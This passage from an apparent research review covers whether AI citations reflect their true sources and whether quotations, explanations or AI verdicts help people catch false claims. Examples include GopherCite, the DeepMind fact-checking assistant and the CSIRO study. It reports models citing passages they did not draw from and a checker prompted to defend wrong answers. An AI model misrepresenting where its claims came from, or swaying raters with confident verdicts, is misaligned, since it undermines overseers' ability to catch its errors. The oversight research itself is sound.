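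The researchers also ran the test without the planted words as a control. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without them, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model had already cited, so the high rate with the planted words isn't evidence that they had an effect. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

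For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the rate was 3% to 15%, depending on the dataset, far below Command R+'s 57%. The two experiments used different models and counted citations differently, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Neither experiment proves that the answers came from the model's memory. Qwen may have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage, but even then the citation doesn't show where the answer came from.

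In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, they found that deciding to cite a passage and drawing the statement from it do not always go together, so a well-formed citation does not prove that the model used the passage.

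Deployed systems show signs of the same problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that many claims were supported only by search results that the agent had retrieved but not cited. Agnoli and colleagues scored the AI Overviews using criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between accuracy and support. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%. This may be because Google's model, Gemini, writes much of the answer from memory and then finds pages to match. Testing this would require comparing its answers with and without search.

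An analysis by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, fits this explanation. Search Engine Land reports that Oumi tested 4,326 searches and found that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% when Google upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A model that has learned more facts in training can answer more questions correctly without finding a page that contains the answer.

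A rater judging a single claim only needs the cited passage to support it, even if the model got the claim elsewhere. Faithfulness, meaning that the model actually drew the claim from the cited source, matters more when the rater checks a few citations and then trusts the rest of the answer. If the model wrote from its sources, three good citations suggest that it was working from good pages. But they are very weak evidence about the unchecked claims if it wrote from memory and added the citations afterwards.

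## How quotations and passages change human accuracy and speed

Few researchers have tested whether quotations make people better at telling true claims from false ones. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on models that cite evidence, only 13% of the studies reviewed deal with quotations in any form. The existing experiments each vary something slightly different, so interpreting their results requires knowing what changed between the groups.

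### Quotations for both answers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 crowdworkers two-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Workers had 90 seconds with the material and another 30 to choose an answer. They rotated through three versions of the task: the full story alone, the story with short quotations for each answer, and the story with quotations and a written argument for each answer.

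Freelance writers who had read the stories chose the quotations. Each writer argued for one answer without knowing whether it was right, and picked up to three passages of at most 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus when a judge in the pilot study chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. One question asked what showed a retired space pilot's humility. The writer defending the wrong answer, the pilot's behaviour at a banquet, made it look reasonable by quoting a genuine line about how he would have preferred something more tangible than a gold watch.

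Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, divided by how they chose the wrong answer. The first column of figures covers the largest group, about half of the questions, and the second gives the range across all three.

| What workers saw | Accuracy, largest group | Range across groups | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 62.5–70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 72.3–74.0% | 54 seconds |
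| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 67.7–71.7% | 57 seconds |

In the largest group, workers made about one-sixth fewer errors with quotations and finished sooner. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the gain is modest but not trivial.

Both answers came with quotations, so the gain can't have come from workers simply accepting any answer with evidence attached. Workers had to choose one answer, and quotations that made both look equally good would not have changed their choice. However, each additional quotation for an answer raised the share of workers choosing it by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 points when workers also saw arguments. Part of this effect may be harmless, since a correct answer probably offers more text to quote.

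This is the cleanest test of whether adding quotations helps, because workers had the full story with or without them. But clicking on a quotation also scrolled the story to the right place and highlighted the words. In a pilot with time limits of 60 to 120 seconds, extra time helped most when workers had only the story, which suggests that quotations helped partly by saving workers time searching. A bigger difference from WebGPT and GopherCite is that people chose these quotations and did so for both sides.

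The arguments did not help. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Almost a quarter of the workers had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspect arguments would be more useful if each side could reply to the other.

### Passages compared with AI explanations

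Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a test closer to the one that WebGPT lacked. They used claims that people had written from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers. Eighty crowdworkers judged 20 claims each, half of them true. There were five groups of 16:

- The first saw only the claim.
- The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that search software had picked.
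- The third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had read the same paragraphs and gave a verdict.
- The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.
- The fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, with citations connecting the two.

Accuracy was 59% with no evidence and 73% with the paragraphs. Because half of the claims were true, the gap between *t* (the share of true claims accepted) and *f* (the share of false ones) grew from 18 percentage points to 46, so the paragraphs helped people tell true claims from false ones and didn't only make them accept more claims. The paragraphs were not quotations in GopherCite's sense, because the software chose them for their resemblance to the claim, and a paragraph that contradicts a claim can resemble it as closely as one that supports it.

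With the explanations, accuracy was about the same, at 74%, and each claim took 1.01 minutes instead of 2.53. But that average doesn't show how people did when ChatGPT was wrong, so the next table sorts the claims by whether its single explanation gave the right verdict. The first, second and fourth groups never saw that explanation, so their results only show how hard the two sets of claims were.

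| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. People who read its explanations were right slightly less often, so they would have done better by always accepting its verdict. Out of 100 claims, they rejected about 8 wrong verdicts and about 10 right ones. One of the most common reasons they gave for believing an explanation was that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs. This happened even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

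The paragraphs protected people from being misled but helped little beyond that on the difficult claims. Accuracy was 54%, which is close to guessing and barely above the 49% people managed with no evidence. Missing evidence explains only part of this. By the paper's figures, ChatGPT was wrong about 44 of the 200 claims, and for about 32 of those the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to reach the right answer. People had trouble finding or combining those sentences. Ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, too many to read carefully in two and a half minutes. People were also more confident after reading the paragraphs than after reading an explanation, including when they were wrong.

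People given both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people given the paragraphs alone, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong. With 16 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The two opposing explanations were not significantly better than the paragraphs either. They resemble the two-sided arguments that Parrish and colleagues tested. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's explanation for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and its explanation against the claim ranked him fifth. Both sounded equally sure, and without a source the reader had little basis for choosing between them. Quotations for each side, unlike these explanations, at least have to come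 from the text.

When people with only an explanation caught an error, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it said that a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then listed facts that confirmed the claim. People who also had the paragraphs mostly caught errors by reading those paragraphs (64%). GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often. They should also make fewer mistakes, but a reader with only the explanation would lose the best clue to the mistakes that remain.

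### Three paragraphs instead of the whole article

Ten paragraphs are a lot to read, so evaluators could instead be shown fewer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. For example, one article was about a Scottish bird, the capercaillie. The correct location for the study it described was Scotland, and the planted wrong answer was Alberta, Canada.

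One group had the whole article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer. The third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Irons and colleagues report how often each group was accurate (*C*) and how often it accepted the AI's answer (*A*). Since 70% of the answers were right,

$$A = 0.7t + 0.3f \qquad C = 0.7t + 0.3(1 - f)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

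$$f = \frac{0.3 + A - C}{0.6}$$

For the group with the whole article, *A* was 71.5% and *C* was 85.7%, so *f* is about 26%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
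| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People shown three paragraphs instead of the whole article accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, and worked 28% faster. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the gap between *t* and *f* stayed at about 65 points. The explanations persuaded people to accept nearly everything, and the gap shrank to about 39 points.

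Overall accuracy barely reflects the problem, and the differences in it between the three groups are not statistically significant. It would be even less informative with a better AI. If 95% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 90% with the article, 84% with the paragraphs and 95% with the explanations. The explanations would have looked like the best aid, although people would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

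The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a second AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had prompted it to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and it only sometimes objected. The 60% figure therefore comes from people relying on a checker that usually defended the answer, right or wrong. An honest checker would do better, and so might a stronger model than the small one used here.

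The type of evidence hardly affected accuracy on short facts, such as a location. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest with the whole article, although the difference from three paragraphs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with the paragraphs did accept significantly fewer of these answers. Irons and colleagues speculate that people reject an answer when they can't find all of it in the text they have. For example, the main finding of the capercaillie article was that putting out food for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. A reader who finds only one of these results in the excerpts can't confirm an answer that gives both.

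Replacing paragraphs with an explanation saved time in both experiments, but people caught fewer errors. Si and colleagues' participants saved a minute and a half per claim, but their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 19 points lower. In the CSIRO study, people saved less than 8 seconds per answer, and their error detection rate fell by about 40 points. By contrast, showing three paragraphs instead of the whole article saved 13 seconds with no apparent loss in error detection. Irons and colleagues connect this difference to older research on automation, in which machines that gather information usually help people, while machines that recommend a decision make them more likely to miss mistakes.

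### Quotation compared with paraphrase

Neither experiment tested whether the evidence should be in the source's own words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, varied exactly that. They had GPT-4 answer questions by stringing together word-for-word quotations, then rewrite each answer in three ways:

- The paraphrased version kept all the information but changed the wording.
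- The "entailed" version could also leave things out and draw conclusions, as long as the quotations supported them.
- The "abstractive" version could add claims of its own.

Thirty-one trained crowdworkers then judged, sentence by sentence, whether the cited sources supported the text. No worker checked the citations for more than one version of the same answer. The researchers divided each worker's times by that worker's average for quoted sentences to allow for differences in reading speed.

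Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones. The slowest sentences, which took about three times as long as quoted ones, came from a separate system in which GPT-4 wrote the answer without sources and software added citations afterwards. They averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences, so evaluators had more to read. But the number of citations doesn't fully explain the difference, because Google's Gemini gave one citation per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than any of the three rewritten versions.

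The comparison between quotation and paraphrase is the best evidence that verbatim wording itself saves time, because the content and sources were the same. With a quotation, readers only need to check whether it misrepresents its context, but with a paraphrase they must also compare two wordings. In a sample of 1,383 citations from the quoted answers, only three failed to support their sentences, all because the quotation was out of context.

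But people found quoted answers less useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version gave four quotations from which a reader could work out that one director was Argentine and the other British, but it never answered the question, whereas the entailed version began with "No". Quoted sentences are quick to check partly because the model leaves the reasoning to the reader, and the measured times don't include that reasoning. Quoted answers were also longer, averaging 57 words compared with 33 for entailed ones, so the time saving over a whole answer is smaller than the saving per sentence.

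GopherCite's format falls in between, with the claim in the model's words and a quotation next to it. A rater still has to compare the claim with the quotation, but the quotation is only a line or two long. Worledge and colleagues measured how long people took to judge whether a source supported a claim, but they note that they did not test whether citations help people detect false statements.

A quotation saves less time if the reader still has to open the source. In the medical test in *Verifiable by Construction*, for example, Claude Opus 5 copied its sources exactly but did not always quote enough to support the whole claim. Checking the whole claim then requires opening the source, which a hurried reader may not do.

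### How often people look at the evidence

Most of these experiments measured people who had the evidence in front of them or had to use it. Irons and colleagues discarded responses to an article if the participant had never opened the PDF, or had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They recruited replacements for people who lost two or more articles this way. This is sensible for learning how evidence affects people who read it, but it doesn't show how many would have read it unprompted.

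In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking things up online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods. These are self-reports, and checking sounds responsible, so respondents probably overstated how much they did it. In separate interviews with eight users, one said they would click on a source but probably not when in a rush. Participants tended to prefer excerpts to bare links because they took less effort to check.

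Warren and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and others, in which people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer but still sometimes relied on wrong answers. Other studies they review found that people often ignore links to outside pages and engage more with evidence that opens inside the answer.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from real conversations. Where the user was responding to something checkable, 28.7% of the messages questioned or disputed the answer, for example by asking for a source or proposing a correction. The other 71.3% continued without doing so, though some of those users may have checked elsewhere, since the records don't show clicks. Some users who questioned an answer may not have looked at any evidence either,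 because the count includes those who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure.

The answers often had no source that users could open. Of the checkable answers, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true share with sources is likely higher, because the saved conversations did not always preserve links that users saw on screen. But even in Perplexity's records, which have a place for sources, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had none attached.

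How quotations are displayed can change how much people check them. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 media professionals develop stories about climate change with an AI assistant. Each worked for 20 minutes with two versions of the assistant, which both gave quotations with numbered links to the sources. One version showed the quotations as plain text. The other added a coloured underline that indicated how closely each quotation matched its source, and clicking on it opened the document at that passage.

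Of the 26 people, 11 opened at least one source when they saw plain quotations, and 17 did when they saw the underlines. The average number of times they opened a source rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance, but looks of under 30 seconds became significantly more common. People also hovered over citations six times as often, although the underlines gave them many more places to hover.

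The colours directed attention to the right quotations. People hovered over those with the weakest matches more often than over those with strong ones. The researchers checked all 84 quotations that the software had marked as partial or weak matches and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that were invented.

Trust in the assistant rose as well, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people's judgments became more accurate. One participant reported trusting the assistant more when they saw a confidence score of 100%, although that score meant only that the quoted words were in the source.

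## Evidence alone compared with evidence plus an AI verdict

The explanations that misled people in Si and colleagues' experiment contained both an argument and a verdict, so we can't tell from the results which of the two misled them. In a study first released in October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checking assistant and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. Some saw only what the assistant had found on the web, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

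### What the assistant produced

The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

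1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for text that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It picked the most relevant quotations from the search results.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It gave an overall verdict, which was "accurate" only if every claim was.

Software checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. GopherCite had looked for a quotation to support its own answer, but this assistant checked a finished sentence by looking for evidence for and against it.

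In the researchers' sample output, the assistant judges the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C "accurate", with 95% confidence. According to its quotations, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. But another of its quotations gives the usual range as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, and the assistant's reasoning leaves this out. A rater would have to read the quotations, not just the reasoning and the verdict, to notice that 100 g could supply as little as an eighth of the daily amount.

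### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and used the most common verdict as the AI's. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of a majority vote among raters, 80.6% and 84.7%, both below the AI's.

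People did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote for the rest. The raters decided 280 sentences, about one in seven, and the combination was right 89.3% of the time. That is 1.6 percentage points better than the AI alone, or about 31 more sentences judged correctly. The gain is probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it.

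Routing also changes what kind of help raters need. The AI's verdict was right for only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, so raters who trusted it would often be wrong.

### Ten groups of raters

For the next wave, the researchers divided a pool of crowdworkers into ten separate groups. Each group had 72 people on average, and each person rated about 36 sentences.

- One group had no assistance.
- One saw the assistant's searches and their results.
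- One saw the search results and the quotations that the assistant had selected.
- Six saw different combinations of its reasoning (always with the quotations), its verdict and its confidence.
- One saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

Raters without assistance could also research the sentences online, so the experiment tests whether evidence picked by an AI adds anything to what raters can find themselves. This is a harder test than a comparison with raters who have no evidence.

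The table shows accuracy on the 280 routed sentences. The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations without a verdict raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but lowered raters' accuracy to below 50% when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score to the reasoning and verdict didn't help, although the score was fairly accurate. Raters were still right only 84% of the time when the AI was right, and did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

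The paper also gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split:

$$0.605 \times 71.3\% + 0.395 \times 61.5\% \approx 67.4\%$$

The quotations therefore improved accuracy by about six points, not four.

This was the only one of the nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). The result is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because if none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. The quotations also did not do significantly better overall than the full display. The stronger evidence for the quotations is in the two middle columns, where the harm from the full display is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

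Search results alone made almost no difference, so the benefit apparently came from the assistant's choice of quotations. The opposing outputs didn't help either. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers suspect raters may have ignored them.

It is less clear that the verdict itself causes the harm. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict and confidence without any reasoning cut the odds of a correct rating by about 30%, which was statistically significant. The odds fell by almost as much, 29%, in one of the groups that saw either the verdict alone or the reasoning without it, but this was not significant. Reasoning can also reveal the verdict, since a rater who reads that "multiple sources confirm" a claim can infer that the AI judged it accurate.

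Raters took longer with every display than without assistance, and much longer with the quotations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. In another test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters offered the bonus, accuracy was 68.9% without assistance and 72.4% with quotations, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, the full display still misled raters when the AI was wrong.

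### The best display depends on how often the AI is right

The quotations came out ahead partly because routing had left raters with the sentences the AI found hardest. Let *p* be the share of sentences on which the AI's verdict is right. If raters behaved as they do in the table, the two displays would give equal accuracy when

$$79.3p + 64(1 - p) = 86p + 45(1 - p)$$

which happens at about *p* = 74%. With a more accurate AI than that, the reasoning and verdict would produce the more accurate ratings. But much of this accuracy would come from raters agreeing with the AI, and a developer who already has the AI's verdict gains nothing from a rater who repeats it. Raters are most useful when they catch its errors, and they did so much more often with the quotations alone.

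### A wrong verdict doesn't mean misleading evidence

The researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, regardless of the quality of its quotations. Suppose a sentence claims that a museum opens every day. If the assistant quotes "Open Tuesday to Sunday" and still calls the sentence accurate, its verdict is wrong but its evidence is excellent. A rater who sees only the quotation will probably notice that the sentence is inaccurate. If the assistant instead quotes "Open daily" from an old page, the evidence is misleading too, and hiding the verdict won't help.

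Both cases count as "AI wrong" in the table. The 64.0% could therefore be an average of high accuracy where the quotations exposed the error and low accuracy where they concealed it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Their result shows that people can often use an AI's evidence without adopting its conclusion, but not that they can resist bad evidence. The experiment also included only about 110 of these sentences, so it could have missed a drop in accuracy of several points.

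The split doesn't give *t* and *f* either, because "AI wrong" includes both true sentences that the AI rejected and false ones that it accepted. Calculating the false positive rate requires the raters' accuracy on the false sentences alone.

### How a verdict changes the way people use evidence

A rater who has already seen the AI's answer may read the evidence differently. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who sided with a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided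 by AI".

Participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 (75%). Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research was of some use. But every participant saw the AI's answer before starting, so the study can't compare them with people who researched the same questions without it. The questions were also very hard for non-experts, and people who knew the subject might have found the errors.

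Explanations can also lead people to read less of the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open two evidence documents. The likelihood of opening both documents was 83% without an explanation and between 55% and 57% with one.

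The explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific parts of the evidence. Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Nobody saw the evidence without a verdict, so the experiment can't show how many of those mistakes the verdict caused.

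An early trial suggests that people may pay little attention to a verdict when evidence is also available. Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false, and some read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that participants would pay attention to the AI's output. Their final results may therefore overstate how much people would rely on a verdict if they were just asked to check a claim.

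### Other ways of showing what an AI thinks

Two follow-up studies that share a lead author with the DeepMind study tested whether showing several possible answers instead of one verdict could avoid over-reliance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

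Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to make the AI's preference less obvious by showing raters up to three answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had got wrong, the majority vote of three unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time. With the list of answers, this fell to 20.6%. Raters seldom chose the correct answer when it was on the list but the AI had ranked another one first. On a set of questions about detecting lies, they chose it only 11% of the time in such cases.

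Shi and colleagues caution that the assistance may not have caused the differences between their groups. Their assistant worked without web search, so raters saw arguments for each answer but no sources they could check. The lack of sources probably explains part of the difference between this result and DeepMind's. Shi and colleagues call evidence without a verdict "a promising starting point" but did not test it, so the support for it still comes mainly from the DeepMind experiments.

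The DeepMind team's routing method has not worked well in other studies either. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the many versions that Shi and colleagues tried averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the raters. Both studies found questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were, so raters couldn't concentrate on the cases where their corrections were most useful.

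### What happened when raters had more practice

After the ten-group experiment, the DeepMind team collected more ratings from people shown the quotations, to take a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the original unassisted ratings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001) and amounts to about 38 more sentences judged correctly.

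But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the new ratings came from a pool that included people who had already taken part. Across all the sentences, unassisted individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one. The table compares the routed combinations.

| Ratings used for the 280 sentences | Accuracy over all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 87.7% |
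| First wave, no assistance | 89.3% |
| Extra ratings, with quotations | 91.3% |
| Later wave, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Later wave, with quotations | 90.5% |
| Later wave, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Later wave, the same plus confidence | 88.9% |

The two-point gain shrinks by half when the 91.3% is compared with the later unassisted result. The rest may come from the number of votes, because the later wave had fewer ratings per sentence and a majority vote is usually more accurate with more voters. Individual ratings, which don't depend on the number of votes, were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences in the extra round with quotations and 74.1% in the later wave without help. That leaves a gain of about one point from the quotations, although the later raters may have had more practice.

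In the later wave, quotations gave no significant benefit. The full display with verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy across the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Experienced raters probably had less to gain from a correct verdict, because they could reach it themselves, but a wrong one could still mislead them. These raters were crowdworkers who had become better at one kind of task, so the result may not hold for harder claims that even practised people can't research alone.

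Practice is only one possible reason for the change. The researchers did not randomly assign people to waves, and the more capable raters may have been more likely to return. In the later wave, people could also take part in more than one group.

Some unassisted raters may have learned to check facts by using the assistant earlier. If so, the quotations had a lasting benefit that does not show up in the later comparison. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this a "skilling effect", meaning the difference between people who lose access to a tool and people who never had it. They distinguish it from the immediate effect of first using a tool and from the effect of getting used to the tool. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes over time.

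In one proposed trial design, some people use a tool throughout, others never use it, and the rest start or stop at randomly chosen times. For the DeepMind assistant, comparing raters who had just lost the quotations with equally practised raters who had never seen them would show whether the evidence had taught the first group anything. Comparing new users with long-term users at the same point in the trial would show whether people check quotations less carefully as they get used to them.

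## Genuine quotations that mislead

When DeepMind's fact-checking assistant gave a wrong verdict, some of its quotations may have helped raters notice the mistake, while others may have kept them from noticing it. A quotation can mislead raters even if software has matched it to its source and they agree that it supports the claim. The table lists six ways this can happen. The ferry and zoo examples are invented.

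| How the quotation misleads | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picked from conflicting evidence | An answer quotes one study, but several others failed to reproduce its result | The other studies |
| Cut from its context | "The ferry runs daily", from a timetable that continues "in summer but never in winter" | The rest of the sentence |
| Metaphor, satire or fiction taken literally | A page about Red Bull gives its slogan, "it gives you wings" | Knowing what kind of text it is |
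| Unreliable source | A website promises that thoughts can make wishes come true | Better sources |
| One side of a contested question | An answer about whether zoos should exist quotes only zoo directors | Their critics' arguments |
| Outdated | An article reports that a vaccine trial is under way | The date, 2006 |

The vaccine example comes from the EBU study. Asked in 2025 whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article almost 20 years old. Outdated text is probably the easiest of these problems to reveal, because software can show the date next to the quotation. The rater still has to judge whether the fact could have changed since then. Models sometimes get this wrong even when they have the right date. In the same study, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of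 his death.

### Supported but not true

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Raters judged the same answers in two evaluations. In one, they saw each claim with its quotation and marked whether it was "plausible" and "supported", as usual. In the other, they saw the claim without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true of the real world and whether it was informative.

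| Model | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without evidence | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

In total, 59.3% of the answers passed the usual test of being supported and plausible, and 22.4% were true. Even if every true answer passed, at least 36.9% of all answers, or 62% of those that passed, were not true.

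GopherCite gave answers that were both true and informative about as often as Gopher did. It gave fewer true answers overall because it almost never avoided the question. On this test, a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. About 10% of Gopher's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions Red Bull's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn outlawed books and the houses that hide them. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible, although they had been instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false.

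The quotations probably didn't fool the raters, whose comments suggest they knew such claims were not literally true, and "wings" is a reasonable reply to a question that alludes to the slogan. On a strict reading, neither quotation supports its claim, because a page can describe a slogan or a plot accurately while the claim about the real world is false. Some of the gap between 59.3% and 22.4% therefore comes from generous judgments of support rather than from errors in the sources. Raters were less generous when GopherCite treated a joke article about palm reading as fact and told the user "you are a heartless pig". They rejected that answer on both counts.

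Requiring a quotation encourages answers like "wings". To support a true answer, GopherCite would have needed a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Nobody has a reason to publish such a page, but the slogan is easy to find and quote. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because the myth that people use only 10% is common enough that someone had written an article debunking it. The requirement therefore works better against popular misconceptions than against claims so obviously false that nobody publishes a denial.

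Menick and colleagues suggest letting models argue from common sense as well as from quotations, but they did not test this. Raters would then have to judge unsourced arguments, which is harder than comparing a claim with a quotation.

The 62% shows that developers can't use the share of supported answers as a measure of truth. It is not an estimate of how often supported answers to ordinary questions are false, because TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately difficult.

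### WebGPT on the same questions

Nakano and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, on which the largest version of WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, more than GPT-3 on both measures. They credit the improvement to WebGPT's use of reliable sources, since Bing filters its results and their instructions asked for trustworthy references.

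WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. One question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, and WebGPT's answer began with the claim that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

These scores look much better than GopherCite's, but several differences make a direct comparison unsafe:

- WebGPT could search repeatedly and choose from 64 attempts, while GopherCite used the results for the original question and chose from 16.
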